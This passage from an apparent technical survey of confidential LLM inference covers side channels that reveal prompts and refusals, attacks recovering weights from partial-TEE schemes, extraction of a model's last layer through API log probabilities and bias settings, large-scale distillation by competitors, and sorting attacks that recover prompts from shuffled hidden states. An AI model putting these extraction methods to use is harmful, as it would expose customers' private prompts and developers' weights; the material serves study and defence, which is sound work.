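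Song and colleagues could sometimes also tell whether the model had refused a request, because some models' refusals are shorter than their answers. Balanced accuracy reached 95.5% for a very small model. It was 65% and 82% in two runs with a 14-billion-weight model, and a third run failed. The method did not work on Mistral-7B, which answered most of the forbidden requests at full length.

All of this required a model that kept part of its data in main memory and wrote to it continuously. Song and colleagues also attacked an ordinary installation of vLLM with LMCache, which writes to main memory in short bursts. The attack did no better than guessing in four configurations. They tested separate processes, containers and user accounts, but not confidential virtual machines.

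Placing customers on different memory controllers almost eliminated the signal. The victim's activity delayed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds when they shared a controller and by 0.3 nanoseconds when they did not. This defence limits where the cloud company can put each customer. The victim can also keep using a constant 256 megabytes of memory so that its activity always looks the same. With this defence, the attacker did no better than guessing. Song and colleagues did not measure how much either defence would slow a production service.

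## Keeping model weights secret while the model runs

The AI company also has something to protect on the cloud company's machine: its model's weights. It could lose the model in three ways:

- Somebody copies the weights from a disk or from memory, and then has the whole model.
- A customer calculates some of the weights from the model's answers.
- A competitor collects many answers and trains its own model to imitate them, without ever obtaining the weights.

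Protected execution guards only against copying. A TEE can stop the operator from reading memory, but it still has to send answers to customers, and the other two methods can work from those answers alone.

### Releasing the key only to an attested machine

Protecting memory doesn't help if the weights arrive as an ordinary file, because the cloud company could copy the file from its disk. The AI company can prevent this by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only after remote attestation. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes such a design, which was still in development, and NVIDIA recommends a similar one:

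1. The AI company encrypts and signs the weights and packs them into a container image, a standard package for server software. The cloud company can store the image but cannot read it.
2. The cloud company starts a confidential virtual machine, which sends attestation evidence to a key broker, an outside service that holds the decryption key.
3. The broker checks the evidence. If the hardware is genuine and the software is the approved release, it sends the key to the virtual machine over an encrypted channel.
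4. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.
5. It encrypts them again to send them to the GPU, which decrypts them in its own protected region.

The AI company checks that the machine's software will not write the weights to a disk. The hospital checks the same machine before sending any records, to make sure the software will not log prompts.

The broker is only as reliable as the attestation evidence. A thief who had extracted an Intel attestation key, as the TEE.fail researchers did, could forge a report for the approved software and receive the decryption key on an unprotected computer. After even one successful theft, a security update can protect the hospital's future prompts, but the AI company cannot take back the copied weights.

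### Hiding the weights from an ordinary GPU

Many computers have a TEE in the CPU but no GPU with a confidential mode, so researchers have designed partial protection, in which a small program in the TEE scrambles the data and an ordinary GPU does most of the arithmetic. An AI company could use this to install its model in a hospital's server room without letting the hospital copy the weights.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) identifies a serious flaw in a common version of this idea. The paper assumes that the TEE is perfect and that the attacker controls everything else, including the operating system and the GPU.

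Their main example follows a design called TransLinkGuard. The AI company shuffles the model's weights into a secret order before delivery, so they produce sensible results only if the TEE shuffles the data to match. An observer could learn the order by comparing the data before and after shuffling, so the TEE also adds random noise. For a list of numbers *a*, noise *m* and a layer's weights *W*, one calculation has three steps:

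1. The TEE adds *m* to *a* and shuffles the sum.
2. The GPU multiplies the result by the shuffled weights. The two shuffles cancel, which gives *(a + m)W*.
3. The TEE subtracts *mW*, which leaves the correct answer, *aW*.

The TEE needs *mW* in order to subtract it, but computing *mW* takes the same large multiplication that the GPU was supposed to handle. With fresh noise for every calculation, a protected Llama 3 8B took 187 seconds to produce its first token. Designers can avoid this by preparing a few noise vectors (lists of random numbers) and their products with *W* at startup. The TEE then mixes the prepared vectors in new random proportions each time. With ten vectors, the first token took 3.61 seconds.

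The mixtures look random but follow a pattern that an attacker can learn. Suppose each list has three numbers and the TEE has prepared only one noise vector, which is (2, 4, 1) after shuffling. The attacker gives the TEE a list of zeros and gets back (10, 20, 5), which is pure noise. All later noise must also be a multiple of (2, 4, 1). The attacker then sends (1, 0, 0) and gets back (6, 12, 4). The nearest multiple is (6, 12, 3), which leaves an extra 1 in third place, so the attacker knows that the secret order moves the first number there.

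The same method works with ten vectors and thousands of positions. Saini and colleagues recovered one layer's secret order in Llama 3 8B with 14,346 queries in about 6.2 minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. A layer of Llama 3.1 405B took about 101 minutes. The reconstructed model scored the same as the original on a mathematics test, and it generated 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the TEE.

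The attack works because the system reuses random noise, which is a known mistake in cryptography. Noise hides a message perfectly if it is used once, but each reuse gives an observer another equation with the same unknowns. Preparing more noise vectors lengthens the attack only in proportion to their number, and a TEE with 128 megabytes of memory has room for at most about 56 per layer. Mixing a random selection of the vectors each time also delayed the attack but did not stop it.

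Saini and colleagues ran the attacks on their own simulations, not on the original developers' software. The table shows what the evidence supports for each scheme they discuss.

| Scheme | Purpose of the reused secrets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| TransLinkGuard | Hide the weights | Attack recovered the weights in a simulated version with precomputed noise |
| Soter | Detect tampering by the GPU | Attack bypassed the checks in a simulation |
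| TSQP | Detect tampering by the GPU | Not attacked separately; described as using Soter's mechanism |
| ShadowNet and SLIP | Hide the weights | Not attacked; listed as using the same three-step pattern |

Soter's TEE mixes test data, for which it already knows the right answers, with the real data it sends to the GPU. It builds each test from ten prepared vectors. An attacker can collect two batches, find the pattern common to both and then recognise every test. A dishonest operator could therefore answer the tests correctly and alter the results for the real data.

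The attack applies to TransLinkGuard only if it uses precomputed noise. Saini and colleagues list it as a design that would need such noise to run at a practical speed, but not as one that explicitly uses it. A version with fresh noise would resist the attack but take about 50 times as long to start answering. Even the version with precomputed noise lost more than 90% of the GPU's normal throughput, a larger loss than in any of the tests of confidential GPUs. An AI company that can get GPUs with a confidential mode therefore has little reason to choose partial protection.

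### Rearranging the weights in GPU memory

Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, make nearly the opposite assumptions about the attacker. They trust the computer that runs the model, including its operating system, hypervisor and drivers. Their attacker is outside that computer, with a probe on the PCIe connection, a neighbouring machine that can reach the GPU's memory, or another GPU on the same network. This attacker gets raw bytes but no record of which bytes belong to which part of the model.

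Serving software normally stores the weights in long, continuous stretches of memory and loads the layers in order, so someone who copies the memory can reassemble the model without a record of where each piece belongs. CloakLM removes these clues in software by loading the layers in random order and scattering the weights across the GPU's memory in two-megabyte blocks. It also fills the idle capacity of the PCIe connection with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it. The GPU still locates the weights through its normal address tables, and Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in generating tokens.

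Jain and colleagues copied a GPU's memory and tried different orders of the blocks until the model gave a known correct answer. Without CloakLM, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time, because its 32 blocks can be arranged in about 10<sup>35</sup> ways, which is too many to try. They did not test whether an attacker could avoid trying every order by recognising neighbouring blocks from the numbers in them.

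The evidence for the PCIe probe is weaker because Jain and colleagues simulated the probe's recordings and tried to reconstruct a small image-type network that sorted inputs into two classes. Shuffling reduced the reconstructed model's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing.

CloakLM leaves the weights unencrypted, and Jain and colleagues say their aim is "cost imposition, not secrecy". It might help against a probe on a GPU whose memory stays unencrypted even in confidential mode. It would not stop a cloud company from using its hypervisor to read the address tables, which is the attack that worries an AI company renting machines.

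### Limiting how fast data can leave

Model weights are very large compared with the text a model produces, so an AI company can also slow down copying by limiting how fast its servers send out data. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte (10<sup>12</sup> bytes) and the servers can send out at most one megabyte (10<sup>6</sup> bytes) per second. Copying all the weights would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. The limit would hardly affect customers, because at roughly four bytes per token, the servers could still send about 250,000 tokens per second.

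The 11.6-day figure assumes that a single limit applies to the total data leaving the system by all routes. If 100 servers each hold the weights and have their own limit of one megabyte per second, a thief who controls all of them can copy a different hundredth of the weights from each and finish in about 2.8 hours. The limit also doesn't prevent someone from physically stealing a disk that holds the weights.

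It also assumes that the thief cannot shrink the file. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight would halve the time to 5.8 days, with some loss of quality. The thief also must not control the limit, since a cloud company that runs the network equipment could raise it. Finally, because the limit only delays the theft, somebody has to notice it and stop it before the copy is complete.

CloakLM's extra traffic also slows copying, but much less. It raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes over PCIe from about 45 seconds to over 8 minutes, a rate of roughly 100 megabytes per second. At that rate, copying a terabyte would take only about three hours.

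### Calculating a layer from the model's answers

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that customers could recover part of a commercial model through its API, the interface their software uses to send requests, without access to the model's servers.

A model's last layer turns a list of a few thousand numbers, *h*, into a score for every token in its vocabulary, often about 100,000. If *L* is the layer's weight matrix, the scores are *z = Lh*, so every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same few thousand columns of *L*. An attacker who collects scores for enough different prompts will find that each new list is a weighted sum of the earlier ones. The number of lists needed equals the model's width, which is the length of *h*. The collected scores also reveal *L*, but only multiplied by an unknown matrix.

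No commercial API returned all the scores, but OpenAI's returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers make any token more or less likely by adding a bias to its score. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to raise four tokens at a time into the top five, compared their log probabilities with that of a fifth token they left unbiased, and subtracted the bias. They repeated this to get the differences between all the scores.

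"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that extracted the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12, with OpenAI's permission. The researchers also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting the last layers of those versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, and did not attempt it.

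The last layer is a small part of a model. In Llama 65B, an open model on which the method was also tested, it has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. The method depends on the last layer being a single matrix multiplication, so it cannot simply be extended to earlier layers.

In early 2024, Google and then OpenAI limited API requests that combine a bias with log probabilities, according to the researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). These limits made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never let customers set a bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

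Later work supports the researchers' caution about these fixes. According to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), OpenAI's API still offered the bias and the most likely token's log probability. A customer could find another token's probability by searching for the smallest bias that made the model choose it. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) extracted a small model's last layer, again up to an unknown transformation, using only the token the model chose after each change of bias. They also used rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic to recover the scores' actual values, whereas earlier methods had found only the differences between them.

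Removing the bias setting would stop these attacks, but log probabilities alone can reveal other details. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identified the number format of a model's scores using 20 log probabilities from a single request. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the scores slightly to hide the model's width. Carlini and colleagues had also considered adding noise, but warned that it could make a model less useful.

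### Training a model to imitate another

Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. A competitor can do the same with answers it buys through an API and get a model with some of the same abilities, however well the original weights are protected.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). The same month, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a letter to a US congressional committee, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

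Anthropic's figures were much higher by September. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives these counts from the company's new report, which named seven companies:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
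| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |

The February counts are from The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026). Some of the increase may reflect better detection. Anthropic also competes with these companies. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much any of their models improved. American security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies that September, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Computer Weekly notes that the American developers are also accused of training on other people's data without permission.

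Anthropic says Alibaba's operators added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning, then used the results to train Alibaba's Qwen models. It also says Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and passed off the answers as its own model's. Those customers would have been misled about which model answered them and which companies received their text.

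A limit on outgoing data would not have prevented any of this. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the answers would total about 600 gigabytes, or less than 0.1 megabytes per second on average over three months. That traffic would look like ordinary customer use.

AI companies therefore try to recognise imitators by their behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* lists Anthropic's measures, which include stricter identity checks for high-risk accounts and software that looks for attempts to extract reasoning and for coordinated activity. Blocking accounts one at a time achieves little, because one reseller ran more than 20,000 at once and mixed the imitators' requests with those of other customers. Anthropic linked Alibaba's roughly 3,500 accounts to a single operation because they used the same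 fixed prompt. It would lose that clue if its service hid prompts from it.

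## Computing on prompts the server cannot read

The hospital's prompt is still readable inside a TEE, but two cryptographic methods avoid this. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties jointly compute a result without revealing their inputs to each other.

Neither method requires the hospital to trust a chip maker. The security of homomorphic encryption depends on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve in a practical amount of time. Multi-party computation is usually secure only if the parties do not pool what they hold. Both methods are slow. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, describe cryptographic inference as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

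### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Suppose a toy version of homomorphic encryption uses 7 as the hospital's secret key and does all arithmetic modulo 1,000, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 1,000. To encrypt the number 3, the hospital picks a random number, 52, and a small error, 2. It computes 52 × 7 + 3 × 100 + 2 = 666 and sends the pair (52, 666). To encrypt 4, it picks 81 and an error of −1, which gives (81, 966).

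The server adds the pairs without having the key and returns (133, 632). The hospital subtracts 133 × 7 from 632 and gets −299, or 701 modulo 1,000. It rounds this to the nearest hundred and divides by 100 to get 7, the correct sum.

The small errors protect the key. Without them, anyone who knew a few of the encrypted numbers could work out the key with ordinary algebra. But the errors grow as the server computes, and once the total exceeds 50, the hospital rounds to the wrong answer. Real schemes use far longer keys and can also multiply two encrypted numbers, which increases the error much faster than addition does.

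*THOR*, by Moon, Yoo and colleagues, uses a scheme called CKKS, which packs 32,768 numbers into one ciphertext and adds or multiplies all of them at once. With the paper's settings, the server can do 13 multiplications in a row before it has to refresh the ciphertext through bootstrapping, a slow operation that allows more multiplications without decrypting anything.

In this design, the hospital converts its tokens into lists of numbers and then encrypts the lists. It therefore needs a copy of the model's embedding table, which holds the list for each token. The AI company has to share that part of its weights with the hospital but can keep the rest private.

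### Splitting a secret between two servers

Many multi-party systems use secret sharing. Suppose the hospital wants to hide the number 5 and all arithmetic is modulo 17. It picks 9 at random, then sends 9 to one server and 13 to another. The shares add to 22, which is 5 modulo 17. A server that holds only the 9 learns nothing about the secret, however much computing power it has, because every value from 0 to 16 is still equally likely.

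If both servers know that a weight is 3, each can multiply its own share by 3. The first gets 3 × 9 = 27, which is 10 modulo 17, and the second gets 3 × 13 = 39, which is 5 modulo 17. The results add to 15, which is 3 times the secret value 5, so the servers have done the multiplication without communicating.

This doesn't work when the weight is also secret, for example because the AI company wants to hide its model from the servers. If the secrets are *x = x₁ + x₂* and *y = y₁ + y₂*, their product includes *x₁y₂* and *x₂y₁*, and neither server has both numbers in either term. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of random numbers *a*, *b* and *c* prepared in advance so that *c = ab*. Each server receives one share of each number.

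Suppose *x* is 5, *y* is 2, and the triple is 3, 1 and 3:

| | Server 1's share | Server 2's share | Sum modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 9 | 13 | 5 |
| *y* | 8 | 11 | 2 |
| *a* | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| *b* | 5 | 13 | 1 |
| *c* | 16 | 4 | 3 |

1. Each server subtracts its share of *a* from its share of *x*, and its share of *b* from its share of *y*.
2. The servers exchange the results and add them. Both now know that *x − a* is 2 and *y − b* is 1. These differences reveal nothing about *x* and *y*, because *a* and *b* are random.
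3. The product *xy* equals *c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)*. Each server calculates its share of this sum, and one of them adds the last term. They get 6 and 4, which add to 10.

Every such multiplication uses up a fresh triple and requires the servers to exchange messages. In *PermLLM* (2024), the user and the model provider do the computation, and a third party prepares the triples in advance. If the third party revealed *a* to the provider, the provider could add it to *x − a* and recover the user's secret.

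The hospital can't detect this collusion, because the parties can compare numbers without leaving a trace in the protocol. Two servers run by the same cloud company would therefore give the hospital little protection.

### The parts of a transformer that are not sums and products

Most of a transformer's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which suits both methods. But every layer also uses functions that need more than addition and multiplication. Softmax turns scores into proportions by taking exponentials and dividing by their total. Normalisation divides by a square root. Activation functions such as GELU apply a nonlinear curve to each number.

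Under homomorphic encryption, the server replaces these functions with polynomials, which need only additions and multiplications. For GELU, Moon and colleagues feed the output of a degree-31 polynomial into a degree-27 polynomial. The server can also use repeated multiplication to divide. To find 1/0.8, it multiplies 0.8 by 1.2 (2 − 0.8) to get 0.96, then multiplies that by 1.04 (2 − 0.96) to get 0.9984. Since this is nearly 1, the product of the two factors, 1.2 × 1.04 = 1.248, is close to the exact answer, 1.25.

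Softmax is harder because its inputs in the tested model ranged from −70 to 70, and no simple polynomial approximates an exponential over that range. Moon and colleagues first shrink the inputs and calculate the proportions from the smaller values. Then they square the proportions and rescale them to add up to 1, which has the same effect as doubling the inputs. For example, proportions of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31. In their test, this procedure needed 30 successive multiplications, not counting the first exponential, so the server has to refresh the ciphertexts several times within one softmax.

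The polynomials are accurate enough for the task tested, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The ordinary model was right 85.29% of the time and the encrypted one 84.80%. Moon and colleagues attribute the drop to errors from the encryption, because the model with all the polynomials but no encryption scored 85.78%. But the test set has only 408 sentence pairs, so the encrypted model got two more wrong than the ordinary one, which is too small a difference to identify a cause. The test also doesn't show how small errors would affect a long generated answer.

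Earlier work avoided some of the difficult functions. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *THE-X*, replaced GELU with the simpler ReLU, and softmax with ReLU and a small neural network. They report a negligible loss of performance, but Moon and colleagues say the method sacrifices accuracy. The method also sends the model's intermediate values to the client, which decrypts them, applies ReLU and encrypts them again. This adds traffic and exposes those values to the client.

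Generating text multiplies all this overhead, because the model has to run again for every token. With homomorphic encryption, the server can't see which token comes next. Either the hospital decrypts the scores, picks a token and sends it back encrypted, or the server has to find the highest score using more polynomials.

### What 0.2 tokens per second means

*THOR* took 10.43 minutes to run BERT-base on 128 tokens using one NVIDIA A100 GPU. BERT-base has 110 million weights, about a seventieth as many as the 8-billion-weight model used to test *OpenPcc*.

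*OpenPcc* gives a rate of 0.2 tokens per second for homomorphic encryption, referring to *THOR*, which reads two sentences and returns one classification rather than generating text. The figure probably comes from dividing the 128 input tokens by the running time of 626 seconds (10.43 minutes). If each new token took a full run, the rate would be about 0.0016 tokens per second, and a 200-token answer would take nearly a day and a half. A system designed for generation could avoid some of that work, but it would probably also need a much larger model.

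More than half of the time went on refreshing ciphertexts:

| Operation | Time | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | 338 seconds | 54% |
| Matrix multiplications | 229 seconds | 37% |
| Softmax, normalisation and GELU | 56 seconds | 9% |
| Final classification | 3 seconds | Under 1% |

The polynomials look cheap in this breakdown, but their long chains of multiplications are one reason the server has to refresh so often.

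Moon and colleagues estimate that NEXUS, an earlier homomorphic system, would need about 79 minutes on four A100s for a single request. The comparison favours *THOR* because NEXUS processes requests in large batches and would do better with many at once.

Newer systems try to reduce other kinds of overhead. *AEGIS* (2026) spreads long encrypted inputs over several GPUs, and *CryptoGen* (2026) reuses an encrypted KV cache during generation. *MOAI* (2026) and *EncFormer* (2026) redesign encrypted transformer inference, so *THOR*'s ten minutes may not be the current limit.

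Systems that combine homomorphic encryption with multi-party computation can finish sooner, but they exchange much more data. One of them, BOLT, sent 25.74 gigabytes for a single run of BERT-base, according to Moon and colleagues. That transfer alone would take about three and a half minutes over a one-gigabit connection. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2024) warns that communication becomes a greater problem as models grow. The paper on Puma, a three-server system from 2023, claimed secure inference with Llama 7B in five minutes.

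SPRINT, a 2026 system, combines secret sharing among several servers with differential privacy, which uses random noise to limit how much a result can reveal about any one input. *OpenPcc* says that the noise is added to the gradients, the corrections made to a model during training, and that the model needs fine-tuning before use. This noise protects training data, so the doctor's prompt would rely on the secret sharing, which protects it only if the servers don't collude.

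### Why shuffled data is easy to recognise

*PermLLM* claims private inference in under 3 seconds over a wide-area network with ChatGLM-6B, a model with more than 6 billion weights. It gains much of this speed by weakening the protection. When the computation reaches a difficult function, the system shuffles the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token) and reveals them to one of the parties, which can then apply the function to ordinary numbers. The systems STIP and Centaur also reveal shuffled hidden states.

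*PermLLM* concedes that shuffling doesn't have the kind of proof that secret sharing has. It argues that the method is safe in practice because a list of thousands of numbers has "an almost infinite number of possible permutations". But this only shows that an attacker can't try every order. Thomas and colleagues recovered the prompts without unshuffling anything:

1. The attacker runs every token in the vocabulary through the model as a one-token prompt and records the hidden states.
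2. The attacker sorts the numbers in each of these states, and in the shuffled states from the real prompt, from smallest to largest. Shuffling a list doesn't change what it looks like once sorted.
3. The closest match reveals the prompt's first token.
4. The attacker keeps that token, tries every possible second token, and continues to the end of the prompt.

For example, if the real list is (0.7, −1.2, 0.3) and the server sees (0.3, 0.7, −1.2), both become (−1.2, 0.3, 0.7) when sorted. Shuffling the token order as well doesn't help, because only one hidden state depends on a single token, and the attacker can find it wherever it is.

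A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 10<sup>255</sup> possible prompts of 50 tokens. But the attacker needs at most 6.4 million guesses, because they can confirm each token before guessing the next. Thomas and colleagues tried likely tokens first, which reduced the search to around 100 guesses per token and about two minutes per prompt.

They tested the attack on 1,000 prompts each for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Even when the numbers and the tokens were shuffled, they recovered between 97.6% and 99.9% of the prompts perfectly, depending on the model and the layer. They cut the prompts to 50 tokens to save time, though smaller tests on unshuffled states worked on prompts of more than 200 tokens. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) also found that an observer can reconstruct prompts from a model's internal states.

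The attacker needs the weights, and the model must read text in one direction, as most chatbots do. An AI company running its own model meets both conditions. STIP and Centaur give the server only shuffled weights and withhold the embedding table, but this does not stop the attack, because the server can still compare the hidden states that the shuffled weights produce, and in many models the last layer contains the same numbers as the embedding table.

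STIP and Centaur also rely on a theorem about distance correlation, a measure of how closely two sets of data are related. Under the theorem, shuffled data is, on average, no more closely related to the original than a single number calculated from the original with random weights. Thomas and colleagues reply that a single number may be enough to tell one token from another. If an attacker can calculate the exact value for every candidate, a low average correlation doesn't stop them from recognising the right one.

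*Hidden No More*, a 2025 conference paper by the same group, reports that the attack also works against various defences that add noise. It proposes a replacement called Cascade and tests it against this attack and earlier ones. Resistance to known attacks is useful evidence, but someone could still find a better attack, as happened with *PermLLM*.

Scrambling the KV cache has similar problems. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) examines KV-Cloak, which disguises cached values with secret shuffles and transformations. The attacker has the server process a known text of 2,048 tokens and uses the result to estimate the secrets. This attack identified all 359,936 tokens in 602 other prompts protected by the same secrets. Changing the secrets reduced the share of tokens identified to 0.4%, but using a new known text restored it to 100%. The attack recovers which tokens are in each block of the cache,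 but the attacker has to use a language model to guess their order. Even an unordered list containing the patient's name and the drug would be a serious leak for the hospital.

### Adding noise that only the TEE can remove

*SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) combines a TEE with an ordinary GPU. As in the partial protection schemes for weights, the TEE adds random noise before the GPU multiplies, then removes the noise's effect from the result. *SpliTEE* hides the prompt rather than the weights. It uses each piece of noise only once, which avoids the flaw that Saini and colleagues exploited.

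Before a request arrives, the TEE prepares the noise and the values it will later subtract. The reported speeds therefore apply to a server that still has unused noise. A busy server could run out and have to wait for the TEE to prepare more.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues tested *SpliTEE* on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. With Llama, it took on average 8.4 times as long as an unprotected GPU, while running the whole model on a CPU protected by Intel TDX took 14 times as long. With Qwen, an 800-token answer took up to 36 seconds, compared with almost 83 on the protected CPU. GPUs with a confidential mode lose far less speed. The paper says only one commercial GPU has such a mode, which is no longer true.

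An older system, Slalom, converts the numbers to integers modulo a prime and adds a random mask from the same range. As with the shares modulo 17, the masked number reveals nothing. *SpliTEE* keeps the model's normal decimal numbers and adds differentially private noise instead. A smaller value of the parameter ε means more noise and more privacy, but also larger rounding errors when the TEE subtracts the noise. The table compares 100 answers of 200 tokens with those from the unprotected Llama model.

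| Masking method | Identical answers | Matching tokens |
|---|---|---|
| *SpliTEE*, ε = 1/√*n* for a prompt of *n* tokens | 10% | 42.6% |
| *SpliTEE*, ε = 1 | 84% | 91.5% |
| *SpliTEE*, ε = 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Slalom, adapted by Batan Arachchige and colleagues | 0% | 20.2% |

Slalom's answers were still close in meaning to the originals, and those that differed were not necessarily worse. Slalom used 8-bit numbers, as it had for image models, so a version tuned for language models might do better.

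*SpliTEE*'s formal guarantee is weak. At ε = 1, an attacker trying to tell apart two inputs that differ in one token would be right at most about 69% of the time, the same as when guessing which of two bell curves, one standard deviation apart, a number came from. But the noisy values leak a little more with each use, and for 100 tokens the rule for combining these leaks gives a separation of √100 × 1 = 10 standard deviations, at which the attacker could almost always be right.

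That calculation covers only one operation. The TEE sends the GPU six operations in each of Llama's 28 layers, plus one at the end, and does so again for each generated token. If every operation gets its own noise, the total for reading a 100-token prompt is about 130. This is a worst-case limit, so the real leakage may be far smaller. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that a full guarantee would have to include all these operations, which they say would require an overwhelming amount of noise.

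The case for *SpliTEE* therefore depends on experiments. Batan Arachchige and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct prompts from the data the GPU receives. Without noise, the reconstructions were about 80% similar in meaning to the originals. With noise at ε = 1, similarity fell to about 5%, and the reconstructions shared no more words with the originals than unrelated prompts do.

The attack also failed at ε = 1,000, with a thousandth of the noise, and succeeded only at 2,500. Batan Arachchige and colleagues take this as evidence that ε = 1 is safe, but it could also mean that the attack was weak. They trained it on only 1,800 prompts, and it used data from one layer at a time. An AI company that knows the weights could instead calculate the expected values for each candidate token, as Thomas and colleagues did, and compare them with the noisy data from all the layers.

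The table separates what each method guarantees from what it only makes harder.

| Method | Proven protection for the prompt | What it only makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | The server cannot read the contents if the mathematical problem is hard and the key stays secret | Nothing further |
| Secret sharing | One party's shares reveal nothing | Nothing further; parties that collude can read everything |
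| Slalom's masking | The GPU learns nothing from a masked input if the TEE holds and the masks are unpredictable and never reused | Nothing further |
| *SpliTEE* | A limit on leakage from each operation, too loose to protect a whole request | Reconstruction by the attacks tested so far |
| *PermLLM*, STIP and Centaur | None for the shuffled hidden states | Trying every possible order |

*THOR*, *PermLLM* and *SpliTEE* assume an honest-but-curious server that follows the protocol. The original Slalom also checks the GPU's multiplications, and zero-knowledge proofs can serve a similar purpose. Without such a check, homomorphic encryption does not protect the hospital from a server that substitutes a different model.

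## Checking that the promised model produced the output

An AI company that can't read the hospital's prompt can still run a cheaper model on it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines model substitution as covertly using a model other than the one the provider advertises and bills for. The replacement might be a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a fine-tuned variant or another developer's model. In the earlier notation, the hospital pays for *f(W, x, r)* and gets *f(W′, x, r)*.

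### What counts as substitution

An honest update also changes the weights, but the provider announces it, so the hospital can test the new model before relying on it. If the provider doesn't announce the change, the hospital's earlier tests no longer apply to the model it is using. The provider's motive doesn't matter. Cai and colleagues count it as substitution when a provider quietly sends requests to a different model at busy times, because the customer still doesn't get the model it chose.

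Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16, which saves memory and usually makes the model faster. A provider can honestly serve an 8-bit model if it advertises it as one, but selling that copy as the full 16-bit model is dishonest.

Randomness makes it harder to check that the promised model produced the output. The server uses random numbers to choose each token, so two different answers to the same question don't prove that the model changed. A checker has to find differences larger than chance would produce.

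Software faults can look just like model substitution. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. The paper also cites tests of companies serving Moonshot's open model Kimi K2, in which some companies matched the reference version's tool use only 61–72% of the time. A check can show that a service departs from its specification, but it usually can't show whether the provider intended the departure.

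### Tests that need only the outputs

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues did this 500 times per model and found that the models gave only a family name and a developer. Questions about size or compression got reliable answers less than 5% of the time. A provider can also add a hidden instruction telling the model to claim another identity.

A better approach is to compare many answers statistically. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collects one set of answers from the service and another from a trusted copy of the model, using the same prompts. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions where both have the same token.

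Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, as do two answers from the service, but an answer from the copy agrees with one from the service at only 9. The test computes 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sources ran the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the result close to zero. To judge whether 6 is large, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two random groups and repeats the calculation, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

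With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% across several kinds of quantisation and watermarking. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 Llama services from nine providers in summer 2024, for under $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Some were further from those weights than a different model would have been.

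A median of 77.4% leaves room for much weaker cases. The test rarely distinguished 16-bit from 32-bit weights, and Cai and colleagues found others:

- **Small compressed models.** The test's power stayed below 20% for 8-bit copies of smaller models, even when every answer came from the compressed copy.
- **Mixed traffic.** With larger models, power fell to about 5% when a fifth of the answers came from the compressed copy. The test wrongly flags an honest provider equally often, so it had become useless.
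- **Writing style.** Earlier work had trained classifiers that told unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy. Classifiers of the same kind scored about 50% on full and compressed copies of one model, which is no better than guessing.
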